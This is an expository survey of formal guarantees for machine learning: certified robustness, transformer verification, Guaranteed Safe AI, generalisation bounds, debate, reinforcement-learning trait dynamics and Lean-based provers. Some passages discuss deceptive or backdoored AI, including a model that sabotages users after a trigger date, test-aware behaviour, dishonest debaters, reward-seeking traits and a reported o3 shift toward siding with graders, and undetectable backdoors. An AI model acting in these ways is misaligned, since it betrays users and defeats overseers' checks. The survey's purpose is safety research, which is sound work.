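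Crude interval bounds work better in the loss than tighter ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites research that attributes this to tighter bounds making the loss change abruptly, so that it is harder to minimise. Networks trained with intervals also adapt to them. The interval calculation ignores minus signs in the weights, so two large terms that nearly cancel, like the two ReLUs in the example, produce a wide interval and a high loss. Training therefore favours parameters that rely less on cancellation. This probably also explains part of the lost accuracy, since cancellation helps networks fit complicated functions.

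### The proof comes after training

Certified training does not guarantee a network whose robustness can be proved. The verifier may be able to prove little about the resulting network, and even a good network will have many inputs without a proof. The developer learns which inputs have proofs by running the verifier on the finished network, one input at a time. Each proof is about one particular θ, so retraining requires new proofs.

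The proof does not depend on how the developer arrived at θ, so nobody has to trust the training code. In the privacy case described earlier, a bug in the training program made the guarantee false. A bug in certified training could make the network less accurate or harder to verify, but it could not invalidate a correct proof about the resulting parameters. As with the guarantees against poisoning, a proof that the label stays the same does not show that the label is correct.

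A network can also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a network with a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It labelled 88.67% of test images correctly when they were unaltered and 72.41% under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. Yet α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten test images.

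They then used this network as a teacher for a second one with the same architecture. The second network learned to give the teacher's answers even when its own input was under attack, and its loss also included L_ver. It labelled 79.21% of unaltered images correctly and withstood AutoAttack on 68.39%, both lower than the teacher's scores. But the verifier proved it robust on 65.08% of the images, so the true share is between 65.08% and 68.39%. For the teacher, only an upper bound of 72.41% is known.

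### The price in accuracy

The table gives the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in the three 2026 papers that report them. These accuracies are now against altered test images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of somewhat larger photographs.

| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | Melis and colleagues |
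| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |

The problem is nearly solved for handwritten digits but not for photographs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network in the table is almost 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than its adversarially trained teacher. SortNet, an older design that limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes, reached 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, but it does much worse than ReLU networks at 2/255.

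Developers control the trade-off mainly through the weight on L_ver. When Melis and colleagues lowered this weight on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because a more accurate network has more correct answers to certify, but it fell steeply once the proofs became too hard to find.

Some of the missing certificates reflect the verifier's time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 was more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.37%, but had a certified accuracy of only 60.28%. However, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network, so the wider one could still be the more robust of the two. Across six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems reached the limit of 1,000 seconds, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer.

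Kaulen and colleagues found that long time limits on verification add little when comparing training methods. Cutting the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the verification time for one method from 1,311 hours to 208 and did not change which networks ranked highest. They suggest that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that published figures are too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images. When the team chose settings using separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The proofs for individual test images remain valid, but a developer should expect to certify a smaller share of new images than the table suggests.

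### Why larger changes are harder

In the small example, suppose x starts at 0.5. If x can move by up to 0.4, the first ReLU is always on, the second is always off, and even interval bounds are exact. If x can move by up to 0.6, both ReLUs are undecided. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, a larger radius leaves more of them undecided, so the bounds get looser and there are more ReLUs to split into cases.

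At 8/255, though, training is now a bigger obstacle than the verifier. The verifier ran out of time on only about 1.3% of images for the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe. The best ReLU network in the table withstood AutoAttack on 36.69% of images and had proofs for 35.84%, so a perfect verifier could add less than one percentage point. The network misclassifies nearly all the images without proofs, either as they are or after an attack. Further progress would have to come from training, which has hardly improved. Plain interval training, a method from the late 2010s, still reaches a certified accuracy of 35.35% with careful tuning.

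### Why transformers are harder

Modern language models are transformers, whose attention layers decide how much each word should influence the others. To do this, they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. In a simpler network, every multiplication is by a fixed weight, so a weighted sum stays linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, explain how to enclose such a product between flat surfaces. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, there are two upper bounds:

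qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U
qk ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L

When q and k both range from −1 to 1, the bounds become q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = k = 0, the product is 0, but both bounds equal 1.

Splitting helps less here than it does with a ReLU. A ReLU is exactly linear once it is fixed as on or off, but a product stays curved however small the pieces are. At the midpoint, the gap between the product and either upper bound is a quarter of the width of q's range times the width of k's. Halving both ranges cuts the gap to a quarter of its size but creates four cases, and the gap never reaches zero. The number of products is also large. For a 20-word sentence, one attention calculation that compares lists of 64 numbers involves 20 × 20 × 64 = 25,600 of them. The layer then applies softmax, which uses exponentials and division to turn the results into proportions and needs its own approximation.

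Earlier work used only one of the two upper bounds. Liu and colleagues combine them by writing the smaller of two quantities a and b as a − relu(a − b), so they can reuse existing methods for tightening ReLU bounds. They tested this on ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including the compact language model TinyBERT, and got tighter results on most of the 1,400 problems. They still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage.

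One set of competition problems, designed to test vision transformers, uses networks with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The designers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the problems allow each pixel to change by no more than 1/255.

Large language models are far too large for this. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, notes that the competition's typical networks have at most a few million parameters, while language models have hundreds of billions. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to small language models such as GPT-2, from 2019, but only one layer at a time. The bounds would become too loose if the proofs followed a change in the input sentence through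 all the layers. They studied auxiliary networks that researchers use to interpret what a language model is computing, and proved limits on how far these could differ from the model. Adding the verifier's bounds to the training of one such network tightened the proven limit by about 90%, so the idea behind certified training is useful outside image classification.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check that covers all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. For 20 of the 50 samples tested, the check confirmed that changes of up to 0.002 in the numbers representing the input text would not alter the model's next token. The check relies on a safety factor of 2, chosen because tests found no false results at that value. A pass is therefore good evidence of robustness to these tiny changes, but not a proof.

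## Could a proof cover the behaviour and aims of a large model?

No large model has such a proof, and nobody has yet written down the exact theorem it would establish. The guarantees described so far concern one prediction, or one small change to a photograph. The developer of an AI agent that writes software and sends emails would want a much broader statement, something like this:

with probability at least 1 − p over the seed s, for every w in W: Pr[A(D, s) causes harm in w] ≤ ε

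"Harm" needs a formal definition. W is a set of mathematical models of the agent's surroundings, and at least one of them has to match reality. The statement is about the training procedure A rather than one finished set of parameters θ, so its proof also needs a theory of which parameters training tends to produce. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave, but it still allows proofs about particular programs.

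### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach that does not require a theory of training. It combines three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. The verifier can produce a proof, a limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a limit with more computation.

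The developer can produce the AI by any method, and nobody needs to understand its inner workings, as long as the verifier can approve the AI or each output it proposes. Lean likewise accepts a valid proof even if a language model guessed it. In a power station, for example, an untrusted AI could propose control settings, and a small trusted program could pass on only those that came with a valid proof.

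Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests miss too much. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. A model that can detect a test might also behave well only during the test.

They grade world models and specifications on separate scales, according to how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification |
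|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data carries hidden assumptions | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Learned causal models, which people test against scientific ones | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts |
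| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited |
| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts |

### Writing down what must not happen

Engineers routinely write formal specifications for narrow tasks, such as requiring a robot to avoid collisions or a drone's controller to keep it within a safe region. Specifications are harder to write for systems that do a wider range of things. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so defining harm requires a detailed model of the world. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of billions of parameters. People also disagree about what counts as harm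 in borderline cases.

Formal definitions of harm exist. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern published one in 2022. Roughly, it counts an action as harmful if the action causes an outcome worse than some default. To apply the definition, a developer has to supply the causal model, the value of each outcome and the default, which takes most of the effort. Even for simple properties, people can easily write a formal statement that differs from what they meant.

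Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. Once a system has met a requirement such as "the chance of a blackout this year is below one in 10,000", it has nothing more to gain. Many reward functions have no such stopping point, so a system can always score higher by going to further extremes.

Specifications of this kind concern outcomes. A proof about a model's aims would need a function that takes θ and returns what the model is trying to achieve, and no such function has an accepted definition. The usual substitute is a behavioural definition, under which a model has an aim if it acts, across a wide range of situations, as something pursuing that aim would. A claim about aims then becomes a claim about behaviour in situations that have not yet arisen, including ones in which the model could avoid correction, so proving it also requires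 a world model.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do, without predicting which, and having the verifier check every one. Proofs about poisoning similarly cover every allowed dataset. Such a model is easier to trust, but if the list is too long, it may be impossible to prove anything safe. For example, if other drivers might swerve at any moment, nobody can prove that a car on the road will avoid a collision.

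Critics argue that formal models of the physical world are too weak to support strong guarantees. No drone comes with a proof that it will not crash, and no DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make smallpox, although such proofs would be worth a great deal of money. Engineers do use formal verification, but it covers less. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it on software for the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. This helped rule out bugs but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

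Biology is even further from what such proofs would require. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell made up of two billion atoms. To predict from physics alone what a new virus would do to a person, they would have to simulate years in the life of some 36 trillion cells, which are also more complicated. They would also need measurements of the person's starting state far more detailed than anyone can now collect.

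Defenders reply that useful guarantees can be much narrower. A DNA synthesiser could refuse to make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and a chip could refuse to run outside a permitted area. Neither guarantee requires simulating a human body. This is a good answer for harms that people can list in advance, but it does not help with a pathogen nobody has thought of, which is one of the dangers people fear most from advanced AI.

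Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give several answers to the charge that the world is too complex. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

When ε is one in 1,000, this is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A controller that acts once a second for a day needs ε below about one in 8.6 million to reach 99%. Somebody also has to estimate ε from data, and that estimate may not hold once a capable AI is choosing the actions. An AI that searches millions of plans for one that passes the check will tend to find plans that the model gets wrong.

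They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to seize control would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the planner's task is easier than the verifier's, because the planner needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while the verifier has to rule out every harmful course of events beforehand.

Their most general answer is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes these explicit. They are right, and a clear list of assumptions would be valuable to an engineer or a regulator. But they also concede much of what the critics say, because the theorem is about the formal model, and confidence that this model fits the world has to come from measurement.

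### From gatekeepers to software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million, in a programme that Dalrymple led until recently. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

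Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning its own models to building tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA turned to cybersecurity first and cancelled a planned funding round for physical applications, though existing projects will run to completion.

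Neither Ammann nor ARIA attributes the new focus to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Still, the focus suits the method, because source code is already a formal object and can be modelled almost exactly. Ammann expects AI agents to produce huge numbers of proofs, leaving people to examine the specifications and assumptions.

### Bounds on average behaviour

The broader claim at the start of this section was about training itself. Generalisation theory, which studies how well a trained model does on new data from the same source, comes closest to providing guarantees about training for large models. One of its main tools is the PAC-Bayes bound, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s.

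Before looking at the data, the developer chooses a probability distribution Q₀ over possible parameters. Training then produces another distribution, Q, from which the developer draws θ. Count each misbehaviour as 1 and everything else as 0. With probability at least 1 − p over the random draw of m training examples, the following holds for every Q at once:

failure rate on new data ≤ failure rate on training data + √[(KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√m/p)) / 2m]

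Both failure rates are averages over θ drawn from Q. KL(Q‖Q₀) is the average of ln(Q(θ)/Q₀(θ)) over the same draws and measures how far training has moved Q from the initial guess Q₀. The bound for language models by Zhu and colleagues, given earlier, has a similar form. If Q₀ gives weight 2⁻ᶜ to a model whose changes compress to C bits, and Q puts all its weight on that model, then KL(Q‖Q₀) equals C ln 2.

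If the model never fails on the training data, a sharper version applies:

failure rate on new data ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√m/p)) / m

With KL = 100, p = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, the failure rate is at most about 1.1%. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about 113 million examples, and an agent that takes a million actions a day could still fail about once a day.

Like the bound by Zhu and colleagues, this one holds only if old and new cases come independently from one distribution. If a fraction d of the new cases come from a different distribution, the model may fail on all of them, so the limit rises by up to d. For example, a model could behave perfectly until it sees a date after 2027 and then sabotage its users. If all the training examples have earlier dates, the bound is true but gives no protection against the sabotage. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume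 that such shifts will happen, because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

### Debate as a training game

Other theorems concern the behaviour that a training game rewards. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training by debate. Two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a judge who could not work out the answer alone, and training rewards the winner.

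Debate works by narrowing a long argument to a piece the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims that a program will give a certain output after a million steps. She must also state what the computer's memory will contain halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and her opponent, Bob, chooses a half to dispute. Alice then states the contents of memory at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. An honest Alice always wins, and a dishonest one loses if Bob chooses correctly every time. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a judge with limited time can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

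This theorem describes an equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy. Optimal play may be beyond any real model. A dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that the honest one knows it contains a mistake but cannot find it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Their result applies to questions that a suitable step-by-step procedure can answer with occasional human judgements.

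The theorems also leave open whether training reaches the equilibrium. A very simple game shows that it might not. One player chooses x and wants the product xy to be large, while the other chooses y and wants it to be small. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose both players improve their choices by gradient steps of size α:

x ← x + αy
y ← y − αx

Each step multiplies the players' distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, they are about 145 times further away after 1,000 steps than when they started. A small change to the rule, in which each player looks one step ahead, stops this divergence in this game. But nobody has proved that debate between large neural networks converges to honest play.

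Getting close to the equilibrium would not be enough either. A debater could lie only on the one question in a million that matters and lose at most about a millionth of the available reward.

### Predicting which traits spread

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely, which resembles natural selection, and several researchers have borrowed equations from genetics to describe it. In an idealised version, let q be the share of a model's answers that show some trait, such as flattering the user. Let a be the average extra reward for answers with the trait. If training raises each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average, then

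dq/dt = a · q(1 − q)

If a stays constant, the odds q/(1 − q) grow by a factor of eᵃᵗ over time t. A trait that starts in 1 in 1,000 answers will appear in about half of all answers when a × t = 7.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make traits more common, so that developers can find and remove the causes of bad ones. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The idealised equation is consistent with this, since a trick that helps with only one task in 100 gains ground only when that task comes up, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can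 gain ground on all of them. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simpler model, put forward a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking took over even when it was made rarer at the outset, provided that training was varied enough.

In a real network, different answers depend on the same parameters θ, so rewarding one changes the probability of others. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) accounts for this with gradients. Let g_R be the gradient of the average reward and g_z the gradient of the average value of a trait z, both with respect to θ. If training follows g_R exactly, z initially changes at the rate g_z · g_R. In all three settings tested, calculations on models before any reinforcement learning correctly predicted whether answers would at first get longer or shorter.

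*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger test. According to its equation, reward rises in proportion to how much rewards still vary between attempts at the same task. The developers fitted one constant to a single run, then predicted how much each component of the reward would rise across 318 training runs. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.79, which leaves nearly 40% of the variation unexplained.

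Forecasts this good could help a developer choose a reward function, but a guarantee would require a limit on the error in every run, and exponential growth magnifies small errors. In the example above, a developer who expects the trait to reach 52% of answers would see it reach 21% if the true value of a is 20% lower than the estimate, and 82% if it is 20% higher. Rare traits are a worse problem because a trait that shows up in one answer in a million will probably not appear in a sample of 10,000, so the developer may not know to look for it. With the same advantage, it needs only twice as long to reach half of all answers as a trait that started at one in 1,000.

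Findings about one model may also not hold for another. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to side with its grader over its users or developers as reinforcement learning went on. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

Aims are harder to predict than visible traits. A model that aims to help people and a model that helps only to get high marks may give the same answers and receive the same reward, as long as the marking is accurate. The aim that training produces then depends on which was more common or easier to reach at the start, and no existing theory can predict this for a large network.

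### Flaws that inspection cannot find

A developer may not be able to avoid all this by proving what is needed about the finished parameters, as verifiers do for small image classifiers. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can backdoor some kinds of model so that no efficient procedure can detect the backdoor by inspecting the finished model.

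An efficient verifier that never approves a model with such a backdoor must therefore also reject almost all clean models of the same kind, because otherwise its verdicts would reveal which models were clean. This applies to verifiers that see only the model. To plant the backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read every parameter, the trainer tampers with the random numbers used in training. Evidence that those numbers came from a trustworthy source would rule out this attack, but that evidence has to come from a record of the training run.

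## What can automated theorem provers prove about training?

Automated theorem provers can prove that idealised training algorithms converge, that gradient calculations are correct, and that average performance carries over to new data from the same source. They can now do much of this with little human help. They cannot yet prove results about real training scripts, which involve rounding errors and graphics processors, mainly because nobody has a complete formal description of what such a script does.

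### How an AI prover works

Most current provers connect a language model to a proof assistant. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EUREKA*, describe one that they run as a public service for researchers. The user submits a Lean file in which the word "sorry" marks each missing proof, and the system fills the gaps by repeating a short cycle:

1. The model looks up results in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and proposes a step.
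2. Lean tries the step, then reports an error or shows what is left to prove.
3. The model reads this response and continues from there, or goes back to an earlier point and tries something else.

Suppose p and q are known facts and the goal is "q and p". One step splits this into two goals, q and p. If the model uses the fact p as a proof of q, Lean rejects it, and the model then tries the fact q.

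When no gaps remain, a separate program confirms that the user's statements have not changed and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel then checks the whole proof again. Checking takes little time compared with searching. When a single agent worked on a problem, the language model took 86% of the time and Lean took 9%.

Developers can also use Lean to train models. The model attempts many proofs and earns a reward for each one that Lean accepts, so nobody has to mark them. AlphaProof, a 2024 Google DeepMind system, combined this kind of learning with search. General-purpose models have since become capable enough that special training is optional. EUREKA, for example, uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model anyone can download, without extra training on proofs.

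Models solve many more problems when they can see Lean's feedback during the search. On *CAM-Bench* (2026), a test in computational and applied mathematics, GPT-5.4 solved 44% of the problems with this feedback. The best model without it solved less than 20%, even with 32 attempts at each problem.

EUREKA proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition, at an average cost of $0.17 each. AI systems have also proved major research results. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released Lean-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson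 describes the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

### Programs that come with proofs

Verifying training software requires proofs about programs as well as about mathematics. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes a specification and an AI writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. In November 2025, he reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny, a language designed for verification, passes most of the small proof steps to an automatic solver, which the user also has to trust. In Lean, the AI has to supply more of the proof itself.

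Tegmark also reported that the success rate on an easier task, adding missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% is the share of programs that at least one model solved. The best single model solved about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

The Lean figure is now badly out of date. The original test, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), includes 189 small programming tasks from a collection called VERINA. In March 2026, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported that GPT-5 could write and verify programs for 64.6% of the VERINA tasks. By November, EUREKA had solved all but one when given the programs and asked only for the proofs. It proved that the remaining task was impossible because its statement lacked a necessary condition.

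| Reported | Test, in Lean | What the AI had to write | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Vericoding benchmark | Program and proof | 27% |
| March 2026 | VERINA | Program and proof | 64.6% |
| November 2026 | VERINA | Proof | 188 of 189 |
| November 2026 | AlgoVeri | Program and proof | 77 of 77 |
| November 2026 | NTP4VC | Proof | 585 of 600 |

On AlgoVeri, as on the 2025 benchmark, the AI receives only a specification. But AlgoVeri has just 77 problems, while the benchmark has 7,141 in Lean, according to the newsletter Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods? (2025), so the two percentages are not directly comparable. It is fairer to compare with earlier results on AlgoVeri, where general models and provers in two previous evaluations solved at most 23.4% of the problems, according to Ganguly and colleagues.

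Much of the improvement probably comes from longer reasoning and repeated use of Lean's feedback. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark with the models' reasoning switched off, and the best model, GPT-5.4, solved only 24.6% of them.

Proofs about real software are harder than short exercises because they depend on definitions scattered across a whole project. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested coding agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 existing projects, including compilers and circuit libraries. Agents with no special tools for Lean solved 93 to 100 of the tasks under the benchmark's rules. They solved 82 to 89 under a stricter rule that also rejects proofs that depend on unfinished proofs elsewhere in the project.

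AI can also write much longer formal proofs. According to a talk by Lean's developers, a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original file. The proof covers only the Lean version, not the C code.

### Proofs that gradients are correct

A mistake in a gradient calculation is hard to spot, because noisy data or a poor choice of model can also make training go badly. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, wrote a small training system called Certigrad in an early version of Lean. They then proved by hand that its gradients were correct. Some models make random choices while computing the loss, so one pass gives only an estimate of the gradient. The theorem is that the estimate is right on average:

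E[B(θ, X)] = ∇E[C(X)]

Here X is the list of values that one pass computes, and its distribution depends on the parameters θ. C is the loss, B is the program's estimate of the gradient, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The theorem assumes that the model is well formed, that the necessary derivatives and averages exist, and that the derivative can be taken inside the average.

A toy example in the paper shows how a failed proof exposes a bug. A programmer needs the derivative of ln(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim that this is correct to

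1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false except at x = 0. The right-hand side is the true derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to correct the program.

Selsam and colleagues assumed basic facts about real numbers instead of proving them, which is risky. Even a harmless-looking rule such as x/x = 1 allows a proof that 0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1 if it omits the condition x ≠ 0. Their first draft left out some conditions of this kind. When they restored them, the theorem needed two more assumptions, but the program did not have to change.

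Training a model in Certigrad took only 7% longer per pass through the data than training the same model in TensorFlow, Google's training software. However, its theorem is about exact real numbers, while the running system used rounded ones and an unverified library for matrix arithmetic.

Newer software covers many more kinds of network, including transformers. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, prove that

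backprop(G, x, v) = (DG(x))ᵀ v

where G is a network written as a graph of simple operations, DG(x) is the matrix of its derivatives at x, and v gives a weight to each output. If the only output is the loss and v = 1, the right-hand side is the gradient of the loss. The theorem applies to any network whose individual operations each have a proof that their derivative is correct. Relu has no derivative at 0, so it needs an extra condition there.

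TorchLean also has training loops, the common optimisers and an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. Running a program inside this model is slow. One stage of a search for a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, the training software that TorchLean imitates. TorchLean can use a graphics processor for speed, but its theorems do not cover the code that runs on it.

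### Proofs that training converges

Gradient descent has had a machine-checked convergence proof since 2024. Suppose the loss f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, and that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. *Formalization of Complexity Analysis of the First-order Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (2024) contains a Lean proof that, for any step size α up to 1/L, after k steps

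f(x_k) − f(x*) ≤ ‖x₀ − x*‖² / (2αk)

where x₀ is the starting point and x* is the minimum. If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least m everywhere, a stronger theorem applies for α up to 2/(m + L):

‖x_k − x*‖² ≤ (1 − 2αmL/(m + L))ᵏ · ‖x₀ − x*‖²

The one-parameter loss from the section on data poisoning, ½(w − x)², has m = L = 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting point at distance 1 from the minimum, the first theorem guarantees that after 50 steps the loss is within 0.1 of its lowest value. The actual difference is about 0.00001. The second theorem guarantees that the squared distance to the minimum is at most 0.005, and the actual value is about 0.00003.

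More precise bounds can come from a computer search. Guo and Ang (2026), in *Lean-PEP*, verify certificates that a numerical solver helps to find. Each certificate writes the bound minus the algorithm's error as a sum of terms that cannot be negative, so the error cannot exceed the bound. Lean checks the sum with exact fractions, and a general theorem connects it to every possible run of the algorithm. One certificate covers two steps of proximal gradient descent, a variant for losses with sharp corners. If the loss F is a smooth convex part plus another convex part, L limits the smooth part's gradient as before, and the start is within R of the minimum, then

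F(x₂) − F(x*) ≤ (62500/499999) · LR²

The fraction is just above 1/8. The general theorem is reusable, so a new certificate needs only a new calculation. A verified version of Abstract Gradient Training could work the same way, with one soundness theorem for all training runs and a separate certificate for each.

Large models learn from random batches of data, which makes the mathematics harder. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) presents a system that takes a published algorithm with its theorem and proof and writes all the necessary Lean code. It formalised 33 stochastic optimisation algorithms without human help, producing 490,693 lines with no gaps.

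The work uncovered 28 errors in the published sources. One concerned sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. Its main theorem assumes that random noise of a certain size does not reduce the average loss, but the published proof applies this assumption to a smaller amount of noise. Take a model with one parameter x and the loss

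0.5 − 0.2 cos x + 0.1 cos 2x

At x = 0 the loss is 0.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the average loss to 0.473, so the assumption holds. But a step in the proof uses smaller noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.75, which lowers the average loss to 0.382, so the step fails. The corrected theorem makes the assumption about the smaller noise instead.

Some new results are now published with Lean proofs. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) includes 7,384 lines of Lean that an AI system wrote for a new accelerated gradient method. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) also includes a Lean version of its main results.

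Convergence is a weak guarantee for a neural network. Because the loss is not convex, the usual theorem shows only that the gradient becomes small on average, and we can infer little from that about how the trained model will behave. These theorems also don't bound the effect an attacker could have by corrupting the data.

### Proofs about performance on new data

Generalisation bounds took longer to formalise, because they rely on advanced probability theory that Lean's library lacked. An earlier proof by Bagnall and Stewart, from 2019, covered only a finite set of possible models. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, removed this restriction. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − p over n training examples, every function f in the chosen class satisfies

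|average of f on the training data − expected value of f on new data| ≤ 2R + b√(2 ln(1/p)/n)

Here b is the largest absolute value any f can take, and in applications f is usually the loss of one possible model. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can match random noise. One computes it by assigning +1 or −1 to each example at random, finding the function whose values agree or disagree most strongly with these signs, and averaging the strength of the match over all assignments and datasets.

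The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the functions are bounded. If there are infinitely many functions, they must also either form a countable class or vary continuously with their parameters. Textbooks often leave out such conditions, and Sonoda and colleagues could not find them all stated in one place.

For linear functions whose weights and inputs both have length at most 1, they also proved that R is at most 1/√n. With 10,000 examples and p = 0.05, the average output on new data is within about 0.045 of the average on the training data, for every such function at once. Large neural networks can fit almost any pattern of signs, so their R is often close to its maximum and the bound is useless.

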